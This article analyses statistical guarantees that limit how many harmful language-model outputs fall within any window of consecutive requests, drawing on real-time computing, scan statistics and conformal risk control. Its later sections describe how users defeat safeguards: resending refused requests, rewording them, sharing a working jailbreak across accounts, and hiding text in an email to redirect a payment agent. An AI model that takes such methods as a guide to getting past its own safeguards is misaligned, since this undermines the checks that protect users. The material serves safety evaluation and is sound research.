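# Bounding the frequency of harmful model outputs over windows of consecutive requests

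## What a limit on every run of requests says

A language model that runs as a service answers a stream of requests, and a small share of its answers may do harm, such as a wrong drug dose or working instructions for a weapon. The usual measure is a rate, such as one harmful output per 1,000 requests. A stricter guarantee limits how many harmful outputs can occur close together. It allows at most k harmful outputs in any w consecutive requests, starting anywhere in the stream.

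If a million requests produce 1,000 harmful outputs, the rate is one per 1,000, whether the harmful outputs are spaced 1,000 requests apart or come all in a row. A limit of one harmful output in any 1,000 consecutive requests caps the total for the million at the same 1,000, but it also rules out the unbroken run, and even two harmful outputs in a row.

### Four guarantees

Let t = 1, 2, 3, ... number the requests in order of arrival. A request is one input that calls for one output, so a long conversation counts as several. Let H_t be 1 if the output for request t is harmful and 0 otherwise. A judge, which can be a person, a written rule or a second model, assigns these labels. *C-SafeGen* (2026), for instance, uses a "guardrail" model that gives each output a risk score between 0 and 1. Any guarantee about the stream of requests applies only to the judge's labels, so it does not account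 for harm that the judge misses. A refusal, in which the system declines to answer or withholds an answer it has drafted, gets the label 0, on the assumption that withholding an answer does no harm.

A window is a run of w consecutive requests. N(T) is the number of harmful outputs among the first T requests, so N(s + w) − N(s) is the number in the window that begins just after request s.

| Guarantee | In symbols | In words |
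|---|---|---|
| Average rate α | N(T)/T settles at or below α as T grows | In the long run, at most a share α of outputs is harmful |
| Cumulative bound B | N(T) ≤ B(T) for every T | Counted from the first request, the total never exceeds a set limit |
| Window limit (k, w) | N(s + w) − N(s) ≤ k for every s | No window of w requests contains more than k harmful outputs |
| Window limit with probability 1 − δ | P(N(s + w) − N(s) ≤ k for every s from 0 to n − w) ≥ 1 − δ | In a stream of n requests, the chance that any window breaks the limit is at most δ |

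An average rate can also refer to a population, meaning that a request drawn at random has at most probability α of producing a harmful output. In the last row, the words "for every s" are inside the probability, so the probability is that all windows keep the limit together. It would be weaker to show only that each single window keeps the limit with probability 99%. A million requests contain 999,001 windows of length 1,000, so under the weaker claim almost 10,000 of them could break the limit on average.

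Twenty labels are enough to make the guarantees disagree:

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0

Suppose the operator wants an average of at most 20%, a running total of at most 0.2T at every moment T, and a window limit of (1, 5), meaning at most one harmful output in any five consecutive requests. Three harmful outputs in twenty requests is 15%, which meets the limit on the average. The running total also stays within its limit, coming closest at request 19, when there have been three harmful outputs and 3.8 are allowed. But all three fall within requests 16 to 20, which breaks the window limit. The probabilistic guarantee could still hold for this system, since δ = 0.05 allows one stream in twenty to break the limit.

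If the three harmful outputs are instead at positions 1, 8 and 15, the average is unchanged and every window of five passes, but the running total fails at the first request, where one harmful output exceeds the allowance of 0.2. It fails only because the cumulative bound allows nothing extra at the start. Cutting the first T requests into blocks of length w shows that a limit of k harmful outputs per window gives N(T) ≤ kT/w + k, so every window limit implies a cumulative bound that allows k extra. A cumulative bound does not imply a similar window limit, because a stretch with few harmful outputs leaves room for a later burst. In the example of the million requests, even a bound of 0.001T harmful outputs at every moment T permits 1,000 in a row if they come last.

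The same gap appears within a single answer. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training a small model to reproduce a larger one's reasoning, notes that a cap d on the average error over T steps allows an error as large as T × d at one step if the rest are perfect. The paper therefore applies the cap to the average over the first t steps, for every t up to T. This limits early errors, but the error allowed at a single step still grows with the number of steps before it, as credit does in a cumulative bound.

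### A form borrowed from missed deadlines

The window limit is older than language models. It comes from real-time computing, the engineering of computers whose calculations must finish by a deadline, such as the controller of an electric steering motor. A hard deadline means that no run of the program may finish late, and a soft one means that any run may. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, defined a class in between: systems that tolerate missed deadlines so long as the number missed within a window has a firm limit. The common version is the (m, K) constraint, which Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, state as at most m missed deadlines among any K consecutive executions. Put harmful outputs in place of missed deadlines and this is the window limit, with m as k and K as w. (The letters are treacherous. In an earlier (m, k) notation, as Maggio,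 Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, point out, m counts the deadlines that a program meets.)

According to Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, a control system with hard deadlines, which it must never miss, leaves the processor underused, samples the machine less often and can control it worse. Limiting only the average failure rate is not an adequate alternative, because a 10% rate can mean one failure in every ten tries or 100 failures in a row after 900 successes, as Hertneck, Linsenmayer and Allgöwer (2020) point out in *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems*. A control loop repeatedly measures an error and corrects it. If one correction fails to arrive, the next can make up for it. During a burst of failures, no new correction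 arrives, and the error may grow until the loop cannot recover.

Maggio and colleagues calculated how long a burst of missed deadlines particular systems can tolerate. One was an unstable test system, comparable to a Segway that has to balance upright, whose controller ran every 10 milliseconds. When the last command stayed in force during the misses, the system was stable with bursts of up to five. The calculation was inconclusive at six and seven, and at eight, which last less than a tenth of a second, some sequences of hits and misses provably made the system unstable. When the command was set to zero instead, the same system tolerated only a single miss. A steering motor was guaranteed to remain stable for up to 17 misses in a row under one way of handling them and for any number under another, because the motor is stable even without control. The tolerable burst therefore depends on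 both the machine and what the system does when it misses a deadline. Long bursts do occur in practice. Vreman and colleagues cite an industrial survey in which a significant share of systems had blackouts of more than ten periods.

Some of the algebra carries over to language models unchanged, since it concerns only sequences of zeros and ones. "Never more than n in a row" is the window limit (n, n + 1). For a fixed count, a longer window is stricter. A system that keeps to 5 harmful outputs in any 1,000 requests also keeps to 5 in any 100. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) call this relation domination, meaning that every sequence that satisfies one constraint also satisfies another. The limit (5, 1,000) still permits five harmful outputs in a row.

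Choosing k and w requires a separate argument about how much harm is tolerable, because the method used for machines does not apply to model outputs. The tool that Huang and colleagues built takes a machine's equations of motion and an (m, K) constraint, and computes starting states from which the machine never leaves its safe region. Nobody has such equations for what a sixth harmful answer does to the people who receive it.

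### Two routes to a window limit

One approach is to show that harmful outputs are so improbable that k + 1 of them will almost never occur in the same window. This argument starts from the probability that a request produces a harmful output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate that probability, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds it for a single prompt. Ordinary testing doesn't establish it, because a model draws its answer from many possible ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal in a test shows only that this one answer was safe. The same prompt may still have a fair chance of producing a harmful answer on the next draw.

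To get a limit for a window from the probability of harm on one request, the developer needs two assumptions. The first is that the probability holds for the requests that will actually arrive, including those from people trying to produce harm. The second is about how outcomes depend on each other. The simplest choice is independence, which means that the outcome of one request carries no information about the next. Independent failures can still cluster by chance, and how often they do requires a separate calculation. A more cautious choice is an upper bound on the conditional harm probability, which is the chance that the next output is harmful given the request and everything that came before. Either choice gives a window limit that holds with probability 1 − δ for a stream of stated length. The limit cannot be certain while any chance of harm remains. On an endless stream of independent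 requests, each with the same small chance of harm, a window full of harmful outputs will eventually occur.

The other route is to watch the outputs and refuse once the budget is spent. If the last w − 1 requests already include k harmful outputs, the system refuses the next one, and goes on refusing until an old harmful output drops out of the window. This needs no probabilities, and the limit holds for any order of requests, even one that an attacker picks. Its assumptions lie elsewhere:

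- The judge must catch the harm, and must do so before the next decision. If a label takes 50 requests to arrive, the system may release 50 more outputs before it learns that it should have stopped.
- The system must always be able to refuse, and refusing must really be harmless, which is doubtful for someone who asks what to do about an overdose.

The limit also makes the model less useful. Once the budget is used up, people with innocent requests get refusals too, and a hostile user could use it up on purpose to shut everyone else out.

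Real-time engineers have long used a similar method. Bernat and Cayssials (2001), in *Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems*, describe a scheduler that normally runs tasks by any method, even one without guarantees, and switches to a "panic mode" whenever it would otherwise risk violating the window constraint. In panic mode the scheduler still completes tasks on time, whereas a language model that refuses stays within its limit by leaving the task undone. A low probability of harm is therefore useful with this approach too, because the lower it is, the less often the system has to stop.

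### What research on language models proves instead

For language models, researchers have mostly proved average or cumulative guarantees. There appears to be no published proof of a window limit for a deployed general-purpose model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sorts thirteen earlier methods of risk control by type of guarantee, and none of the types is a window limit. The guarantees hold with high probability for a fixed set-up, on average in the long run, at each moment taken alone, or at all moments together.

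Khosravi and Huo's motivating case comes close to needing a limit on every run of requests. A hospital runs a small medical model under a contract that caps failures, as recorded by an automatic checker, at 5% of released answers. Khosravi and Huo argue that a long-run average is no use to this hospital, because an early cluster of failures already breaches the contract. They prove a cumulative guarantee that, with high probability, the share of failures among all answers released so far always stays below 5% plus a slack that shrinks as more answers are released. This is much stronger than a guarantee on the long-run average, but the slack is largest at the start, when the early cluster would occur, and later a long record of good answers leaves room for many failures in a row. Even without the slack, if 10,000 released answers included 200 failures, the next 315 answers could all fail before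 the overall share passed 5%.

A cap on the total is the extreme case of a cumulative bound. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) studies a theoretical problem in which a program must produce valid new strings of an unknown language, and bounds the number of mistakes the program makes over the whole run. If the bound is B, no window can contain more than B mistakes, but a single window may contain all B.

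Sometimes a window limit lies just beyond a published theorem. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, set a threshold before each response and count a violation if the response's risk score, which arrives afterwards, exceeds it. They want the violation rate near a target α and, "more usefully", without long stretches at a much higher rate. Their method keeps a running level a_t and updates it after every response:

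a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(α − v_t)

Here v_t is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. They show that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. They then sum the update from the first response to the last to prove that the average violation rate approaches α. Their theorem covers only this average, but the same sum over any window of length w gives at most αw + 1/γ + 2 violations in that window, whatever the data. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 32 violations in any 100 consecutive responses.

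A response that is riskier than its threshold counts as a violation, but it is not necessarily harmful. If "harmful" means scoring above some cut-off, and the system withholds every response whose threshold is above that cut-off, then every harmful response it releases is also a violation. The limit on violations therefore also applies to harmful releases, provided that withheld responses are scored too. This limit is loose, and with these settings it would allow every response in a window of 24 or fewer to be harmful.

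## How failures cluster when requests are independent

In the simplest case, every request has the same probability p of producing a harmful output, and no outcome affects any other. Real traffic does not behave this way, especially when some users are trying to cause harm, but the calculation shows how much clustering chance alone produces.

### From one window to all of them

In a single window chosen in advance, the number of harmful outputs follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j harmful outputs among w requests is

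P(j) = C(w, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(w − j)

where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose which j requests go wrong. Take p = 1 in 10,000 and w = 1,000, so that a window contains 0.1 harmful outputs on average. The probability of three or more is then 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,500, and the probability of four or more is about 1 in 260,000.

Those are the odds for requests 1 to 1,000, or for any other thousand picked beforehand. But a window limit has to hold in all 999,001 windows of a stream of one million requests. Statisticians call the largest count in any window the scan statistic. Lun, Fischer and colleagues use it in *Detecting Flood‐Rich and Flood‐Poor Periods in Annual Peak Discharges Across Europe* (2020) to look for runs of years with unusually many floods. They point out that overlapping windows depend on each other even when the years are independent.

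The union bound is too loose to be useful here because the windows overlap. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For windows with three or more harmful outputs, that sum is 999,001 × 0.000154, or about 154, while a probability can never exceed 1. The sum is so large because it counts the same cluster many times. If three harmful outputs fall within a stretch of 500 requests, about 500 different windows contain all three. Cutting the stream into 1,000 separate blocks gives a probability of 0.14, which is too low because it misses every cluster that straddles a boundary.

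It works much better to count clusters by their first harmful output. If some window contains more than k harmful outputs, then the first of them has at least k others among the w − 1 requests that follow it. In a stream of n requests this gives

P(some window contains more than k) ≤ n × p × P(at least k harmful outputs in w − 1 requests)

For k = 2 in the example, the stream produces 100 harmful outputs on average, and each has a 0.00467 chance of being followed by at least two more within the next 999 requests. Multiplying these gives 0.47 expected clusters, which is also the upper bound on the probability of at least one cluster. If we treat clusters as rare, independent events, that probability is 1 − e^(−0.47), or 0.37. This is still slightly too high because four harmful outputs close together can count as two clusters.

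Joseph Naus, who began the study of the scan statistic in the 1960s, found an approximation that corrects for this. Let Q2 be the probability that a stream of length 2w contains no window with more than k harmful outputs, and Q3 the same probability for length 3w. Naus derived exact formulas for both. The ratio Q3/Q2 is the chance that a third block of w requests brings no violation, given that the first two brought none. Naus's approximation applies the same ratio to every later block:

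P(no window contains more than k) ≈ Q2 × (Q3/Q2)^(n/w − 2)

For k = 2, Q2 is 0.999406 and Q3 is 0.998970. Raising Q3/Q2 to the power 998 and multiplying by Q2 gives 0.647, so the chance that some window contains three or more harmful outputs is about 0.35.

| Harmful outputs in a window | Chance in one fixed window | Union bound over all windows | Bound by first harmful output | Naus's approximation |
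|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.00015 | 154 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 or more | 0.0000038 | 3.8 | 0.0154 | 0.0145 |
| 5 or more | 0.000000076 | 0.076 | 0.00038 | 0.00037 |

An operator who promised at most two harmful outputs in any 1,000 requests would therefore break the promise in about one such stream in three. A limit of three would fail in about 1.5% of streams, and a limit of four in about 0.04%. If the operator accepts δ = 0.05, the smallest limit they can promise is three, which is 30 times the average number of harmful outputs in a window.

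*Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) calls the approximation accurate but notes that it rests on a heuristic assumption that what happens in the next block depends only on the recent past. A safety argument may need a firmer guarantee. Glaz and Naus (1991), in *Tight Bounds and Approximations for Scan Statistic Probabilities for Discrete Data*, derive bounds on the same probability. Amărioarei (2012), in *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences*, combines Q2 and Q3 in a slightly different formula with a proven limit on its error. For three or more harmful outputs in the example, this formula gives 0.3534 with an error of at most 0.0004. The bound by first harmful output is also proven, and for the rarer clusters it is close enough to use alone with little loss of accuracy.

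The same calculation can test for independence. Lun and colleagues applied it to flood records from 2,201 measuring stations across Europe and found two to three times as many unusual periods as chance would produce. An operator who believes that p is 1 in 10,000, and then finds five harmful outputs within 1,000 requests, should doubt either that rate or the assumption that requests are independent.

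### What testing establishes about p

The true value of p is unknown, so a developer has to bound it from tests. If n independent test requests are drawn from the same population as the real ones, the probability that none produces harmful output is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. To show at 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 29,956 tests with no harmful output, or roughly the 30,000 that the rule gives.

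When the tests turn up some harm, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. For x harmful outputs in n trials, the upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer harmful outputs is 5%. One harmful output in 30,000 trials gives an upper limit of 1.6 in 10,000, nearly five times the observed rate. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000 with one harmful output, the developer needs about 47,000 trials. These limits are one-sided. The full Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit and by convention allows 2.5% for error on each side, which raises the number of trials needed when there are no harmful outputs to about 37,000.

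The trials must also be independent. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson limit in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* for AI agents that operate software such as email and payment systems. Each trial is a single field in a command, such as the recipient of a payment, and one task can produce several similar fields. If those fields succeed or fail together, counting each as a separate trial makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One remedy they suggest is to keep one field per task. A developer who tests a chatbot with 30,000 rewordings of 300 questions has the same problem.

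A larger p always makes a cluster more likely, so the window calculation can use the upper limit on p. The table shows the chance of at least one cluster in a million requests when w = 1,000 and p equals its upper limit.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on p | 3 or more in some window | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
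| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000002 | under 0.00000001 |

The chance that some window contains j harmful outputs grows roughly as p^j while that chance is small, so doubling p multiplies the chance of a cluster of five by almost 30. Small differences in the test record can therefore change the chance of a cluster a great deal. With one harmful output in 30,000 trials instead of none, the chance of four or more in some window rises from 0.015 to 0.08.

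The 95% describes how reliable the test is, and the 0.015 describes what may happen after release if the bound on p is right. Suppose a developer releases a model only after 30,000 clean trials. For each p, multiply the chance of passing by the chance of later breaking a limit of three per 1,000 within a million requests. The product is small when p is high, because the model rarely passes, and when p is low, because it rarely breaks the limit. It peaks at about 0.0008, when p is about 1.25 in 10,000. Before testing, then, the chance that a model will pass and later break the limit is at most about 0.0008. The chance of breaking the limit can be higher for a model that has already passed. If most of the models submitted were dangerous, most of those that passed might be dangerous too.

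### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

The calculation so far takes the system's behaviour as given. Many systems assign each draft answer a risk score and withhold the answer if the score is above a threshold. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose that threshold so that the expected harm stays below a target α.

Suppose there are n examples, each with a score and a label. For a threshold τ, let L_i(τ) be 1 if example i is harmful and its score is low enough for release, and 0 otherwise. The rule, as Rahman and colleagues state it, is to choose the largest τ for which

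(L_1(τ) + ... + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 9,999 examples and a target of 1 in 1,000, the left side is the number of harmful examples released, plus one, divided by 10,000. The threshold can rise as long as it releases at most nine harmful examples.

The extra one stands for the next request, whose label is not yet known, and the rule counts that request as harmful. Suppose its label were known and the threshold were set from all n + 1 examples. The share of harmful releases among them would be at most α. If the examples and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new request is no more likely than any other to be a harmful release, so its chance of being one is also at most α. The threshold actually used is at least as strict, because it is set as if the new request were harmful, whatever its true label. The bound therefore holds for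 any model and any score, though a poor score makes the system withhold more harmless answers.

The guarantee averages over both the requests that might arrive next and the sets of examples that the developer might have collected. The rule therefore allows an unlucky set to give a threshold that is too loose, so long as other sets compensate. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the rule needs only 9,999 examples, a third of the number required under the rule of three, and it then picks a threshold that releases none of the harmful ones. But zero harmful releases in 9,999 examples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of finding four or more harmful releases in some window of 1,000, over a million requests, is about 0.6, compared with 0.015 at the target rate. Every request after calibration shares the same threshold, so a threshold that is too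 loose affects all the windows at once.

An expected value alone gives only a weak limit on the number of harmful outputs in a window. If each request has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, a window of 1,000 requests has an expected count of at most 0.1. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of four or more in one fixed window to 0.1/4, or 0.025, compared with 0.0000038 under independence. Over a million requests, the expected count is at most 100, which would allow even a system that produces 100 harmful outputs in a row in every million requests.

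Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the 100 harmful outputs equally likely, which rules out that last system. Once the total number of harmful outputs is known, exchangeability is enough to calculate how likely they are to cluster. For a 51-year record with ten floods, Lun and colleagues calculate a 0.036 chance that some ten-year window contains at least six. For exactly 100 harmful outputs in a million requests, the chance of three in some window of 1,000 is again about 0.35.

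Exchangeability does not determine the total number of harmful outputs. Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide which of two versions of a model to release. One version never produces harmful outputs, and the other does so on 1 in 5,000 requests. The average over the coin toss is 1 in 10,000, and the stream is exchangeable because no position in it differs from any other. The harmful version has a 0.19 chance of producing four or more harmful outputs in some window, so the overall chance is half that, or about 0.09. This is six times the chance for independent requests with the same average.

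Exchangeability also fails if requests in deployment come from a different population than the labelled set. Rahman and colleagues give the standard correction, which bounds expected harm by α plus the total variation distance between the two populations. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. For rare harms, it can be much larger than α. If α is 1 in 10,000 and the distance is 0.01, the bound rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times α.

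### Certificates for language models

Two papers on language models give guarantees that hold at a chosen confidence rather than on average over sets of examples. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that picks the largest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson limit stays within the target. The true rate is then also within the target with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. *C-SafeGen* takes the smaller of two upper limits, one of them based on the binomial distribution. Its main theorem is worded as if it bounded the risk of each output, but the proof bounds the mean risk. If requests are independent, a bound on the mean is enough for the window calculation. The difficulty is that the bound can be high. In one experiment, *C-SafeGen* certifies settings that keep the mean risk, as scored by a guardrail model, below 10%. If those scores are accurate probabilities, a mean of 10% would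 produce an average of about 100 harmful outputs per window of 1,000 requests.

Some targets are impossible for any method of this kind to meet. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives the minimum share of requests that a system must decline when its error rate μ is above the target α for the answers it releases. That share is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α), even if every declined request would have been an error. For example, a 72-billion-parameter model that picked out names in news text with a 24% error rate would have to decline at least 15.6% of its inputs to reach 10%.

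Kotte's errors are wrong answers to tasks such as extracting names or answering factual questions, not harmful content. If a model does harm once in 1,000 requests and the target is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a minimum of only 0.09% of answers withheld. Reaching that minimum takes a score that ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one. If the score carries no information, withholding more answers doesn't change the rate of harm among those released, and the only way to meet the target is to release nothing. For rare harms, the quality of the score is therefore more likely to be the obstacle than the minimum.

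Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20% error, and certified only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. The certificates were reliable on fresh data of the same kind. Pooled over five random splits of the data, the weakest bound had one failure among 261 certificates, and Kotte gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 2.1% on the failure rate. When Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The model's error rate was at least 40% on every new dataset, against a target of 10%, so no threshold could have met the target without declining at least a third of the inputs.

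Rahman and colleagues show how a certified overall violation rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of field. In their example, an agent reads an invoice and makes a payment. Hidden text in an email may try to change the account number, which matters far more than a changed word in the body of a message. If a kind of field makes up a share s of all fields, an overall limit of α permits a rate of α/s for that kind, since all the violations could fall there. Fields that decide where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit permits a rate of about 8% among them. On one benchmark of attacks, a system with a 10% overall limit had violations in only 2.9% of fields but let through every attack on the fields that decide the destination.

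Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each. No calibration set had more than 22 examples of passwords and other credentials. A 1% target needs 99 examples under the averaged rule and about 300 at 95% confidence, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields. The stricter thresholds also made the agents less useful. On recorded runs, the agents completed an estimated 25% of tasks, compared with 35% without any defence.

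The same arithmetic applies to windows whenever similar requests arrive together. In the earlier example of a million requests with an average of 1 harmful output in 10,000, if all the harm comes from one kind of request that makes up 12% of traffic, the rate within that kind is 1 in 1,200. If these requests arrive at random among the others, the chance of four or more harmful outputs in some window of 1,000 is still about 0.015. If a customer submits all 120,000 in one batch, the chance is above 0.9, even though the outcomes are still independent and the average rate has not changed.

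## How adversarial users break independence

An average of 1 harmful output in 10,000 requests can also come from a very small fraction of the requests. Suppose that, of a million requests, 999,800 never produce a harmful output and each of the other 200 has a 50% chance of producing one. The expected total is still 100 harmful outputs, or 1 in 10,000 requests.

If the 200 risky requests arrive at random among the rest, this again makes little difference to how often harmful outputs cluster. If one person sends all 200 in a row, about 100 harmful outputs occur within 200 requests (between 86 and 114 in about 95% of such batches). Under independence, the chance that any window of 1,000 would contain five or more was 0.0004. An operator who relied on that figure to promise at most four per window would see about 25 times that many.

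Random testing can't distinguish this traffic from traffic in which every request has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful output. A test of 30,000 requests comes out clean about 5% of the time in both cases, because one answer per request measures only the average risk. To tell them apart, a tester has to resend a request that has already produced a harmful output. The repeat is harmful 1 time in 10,000 if all requests are equally risky, but half the time if the harm comes from the 200 risky requests. A user who wants harmful outputs will routinely resend a request that has produced one.

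### Retrying after a refusal

The simplest response to a refusal is to send the same request again. Suppose that each try has the same chance p of producing a harmful output, and that separate tries of one request are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives

P(at least one harmful output in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1%, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p tries, by the same approximation that gives the rule of three.

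If each of n requests has probability p of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is np. The chance of at least one is close to np only when np is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses np to approximate this chance for a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and gets 1. The exact chance is 0.63 if the requests are independent.

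The same paper measured how repeated sampling affects how often five small open models answer harmfully. It used 313 undisguised harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once and Olmo-3-7B 17.9%.

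Such figures count the requests that ever succeed, so they are a poor guide to p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns of this after an experiment with 100 plain repetitions of each of 50 requests. By manual inspection, about 42% of the requests, or 21, succeeded at least once. The rate of harm per answer could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% (21 of 5,000 answers), if each of those requests succeeded once, to 42%, if each succeeded every time. A window of 1,000 such answers would contain about 4 harmful outputs at the lower rate and 420 at the higher. The count also depends on the judge. An automatic check that looked only for refusal phrases scored all 50 requests as successes, and some of the answers it counted were incoherent.

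A user who stops at the first success adds one harmful output to the stream, however many tries it took. Retrying produces many harmful outputs in one window only when the tries continue after the first success, for instance because a program sends hundreds of requests in parallel without waiting for answers.

### When the risk differs from request to request

The retry formula takes p as given, but p differs greatly between requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 configurations that varied the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The model refused 83% of the time. If each decision had been an independent draw from the overall mix, only about 2.5% of the prompts would have received the same decision all 20 times, but 68% did, so the outcome depended mostly on the prompt. For the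 other 32%, the decision changed at least once, and these are the prompts where a retry might change the result. When a different model judged the answers, this share was 27%.

This kind of variation does not invalidate the earlier calculation as long as each request is drawn independently from the same traffic. The calculation no longer holds when the same request is repeated.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Each harmful request gets its own p from this distribution and keeps it, and separate tries of that request are then independent. To find the chance that a randomly chosen request withstands n tries, one averages (1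 − p)^n over the distribution:

P(no harmful output in n tries) = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + n) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + n)) ≈ C × n^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) does not depend on n. The approximation holds when n is large.

With a single fixed p, the chance of withstanding n tries shrinks exponentially, so a fixed number of extra tries always halves it. Under the Beta model the number of tries has to grow by a fixed factor instead. When a = 0.4, it takes 5.7 times as many tries to halve the share of requests that still hold out. The easy requests succeed early, and those that remain are the hard ones. A larger a means faster growth in the share that succeeds. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its theorem is clear.)

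Feng and colleagues tested the Beta model on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack method, language model and judge. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the fixed-p formula, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assigns p = 0 to any request that failed all 100 times, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. In one combination, 93% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 tries, while the simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta model 89%. The two language models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values are specific to the requests and method that produced them.

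Their predictions concern the chance of at least one success, whereas a window limit depends on the total number. Under the same model, variation in p makes a repeated request less likely to produce any harmful output but far more likely to produce several. For example, a = 0.01 and b = 99.99 give an average p of 1 in 10,000, although fewer than 1 request in 50 has a p above 1 in 1,000. If a user picks one request at random and sends it 1,000 times, the expected number of harmful outputs is 0.1, the same as when every request has equal risk. The chance of at least one falls from 0.095 to 0.024, because most requests almost never produce one, but the chance of four or more rises about 2,000-fold, from 0.0000038 to 0.008.

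### Repeating and rewording what worked

A user with some experience doesn't pick at random. A harmful output is evidence that the request behind it is one of the riskier ones. Under the Beta model, after k harmful outputs in n tries of a request, the chance that the next try is harmful is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With the values above, this chance is 1 in 10,000 before the first try. One harmful output raises it to 1 in 100, and a second in a row raises it to about 1 in 50, while one failure barely lowers it. A user who repeats what works and drops what fails can therefore raise the chance a hundredfold with a single success and no skill. In the example of the 200 risky requests, a single success raises it from 1 in 10,000 to one half. This happens even if the model keeps no memory between requests, because the user remembers what worked.

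A user can also raise p by rewording the request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* finds that even innocent rewordings can change p by several orders of magnitude, so a user who reads each answer and adjusts the next request can search for a wording with a high p. Users do something similar in real traffic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI described Russian-language operators who were refused when they asked directly for malware and then sought coding help step by step. This case shows that users adapt, but it doesn't measure how much they gain, and it also involves harm assembled from harmless answers.

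Adaptation breaks exchangeability as well as independence, because the order of the requests matters. Harmful outputs come late, after the search has succeeded, so if conformal risk control set a threshold using labelled examples from the early part of the stream, it would be too loose for the rest. The Beta model also doesn't account for adaptation. It treats separate tries of a request as independent, so its predictions are probably too low for a user who learns from earlier tries.

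The window calculation still holds for an adaptive user if p is an upper bound on the conditional harm probability. No strategy can then make a high count in a window more likely than it would be with independent requests of risk p, and the bound by first harmful output still holds. But p must now cover the riskiest request a user can find. If someone knows a request that produces harmful output half the time, p must be at least one half, and the calculation allows about 500 harmful outputs in a window of 1,000, however low the average risk over ordinary traffic.

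### Passing a working request on

A provider can limit how many requests one account sends, and can close an account that keeps producing harmful outputs. Neither measure helps much if a user posts a request that elicits harmful outputs where others can copy it. If the request works about half the time, 200 people who each send it once produce about 100 harmful outputs, as many as one person who sends it 200 times, but no account produces more than one. One person with many accounts can do the same.

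Providers have found accounts that work together. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a "cluster" of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for producing comments and cartoons against US technology policy and tariffs. Fortune (2026) reported another banned cluster, which OpenAI linked to a pro-Russian influence operation. In both cases, "cluster" means accounts that OpenAI judged to belong together, not harmful outputs that occur close together in a stream.

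To set a window limit, it would help to know the share of harmful outputs that come from accounts with an earlier one, or the chance that an account's first harmful output is followed by another within its next 1,000 requests. We found no such figure from any provider for 2025 or 2026, so an operator has to measure the dependence in its own logs or assume the worst case.

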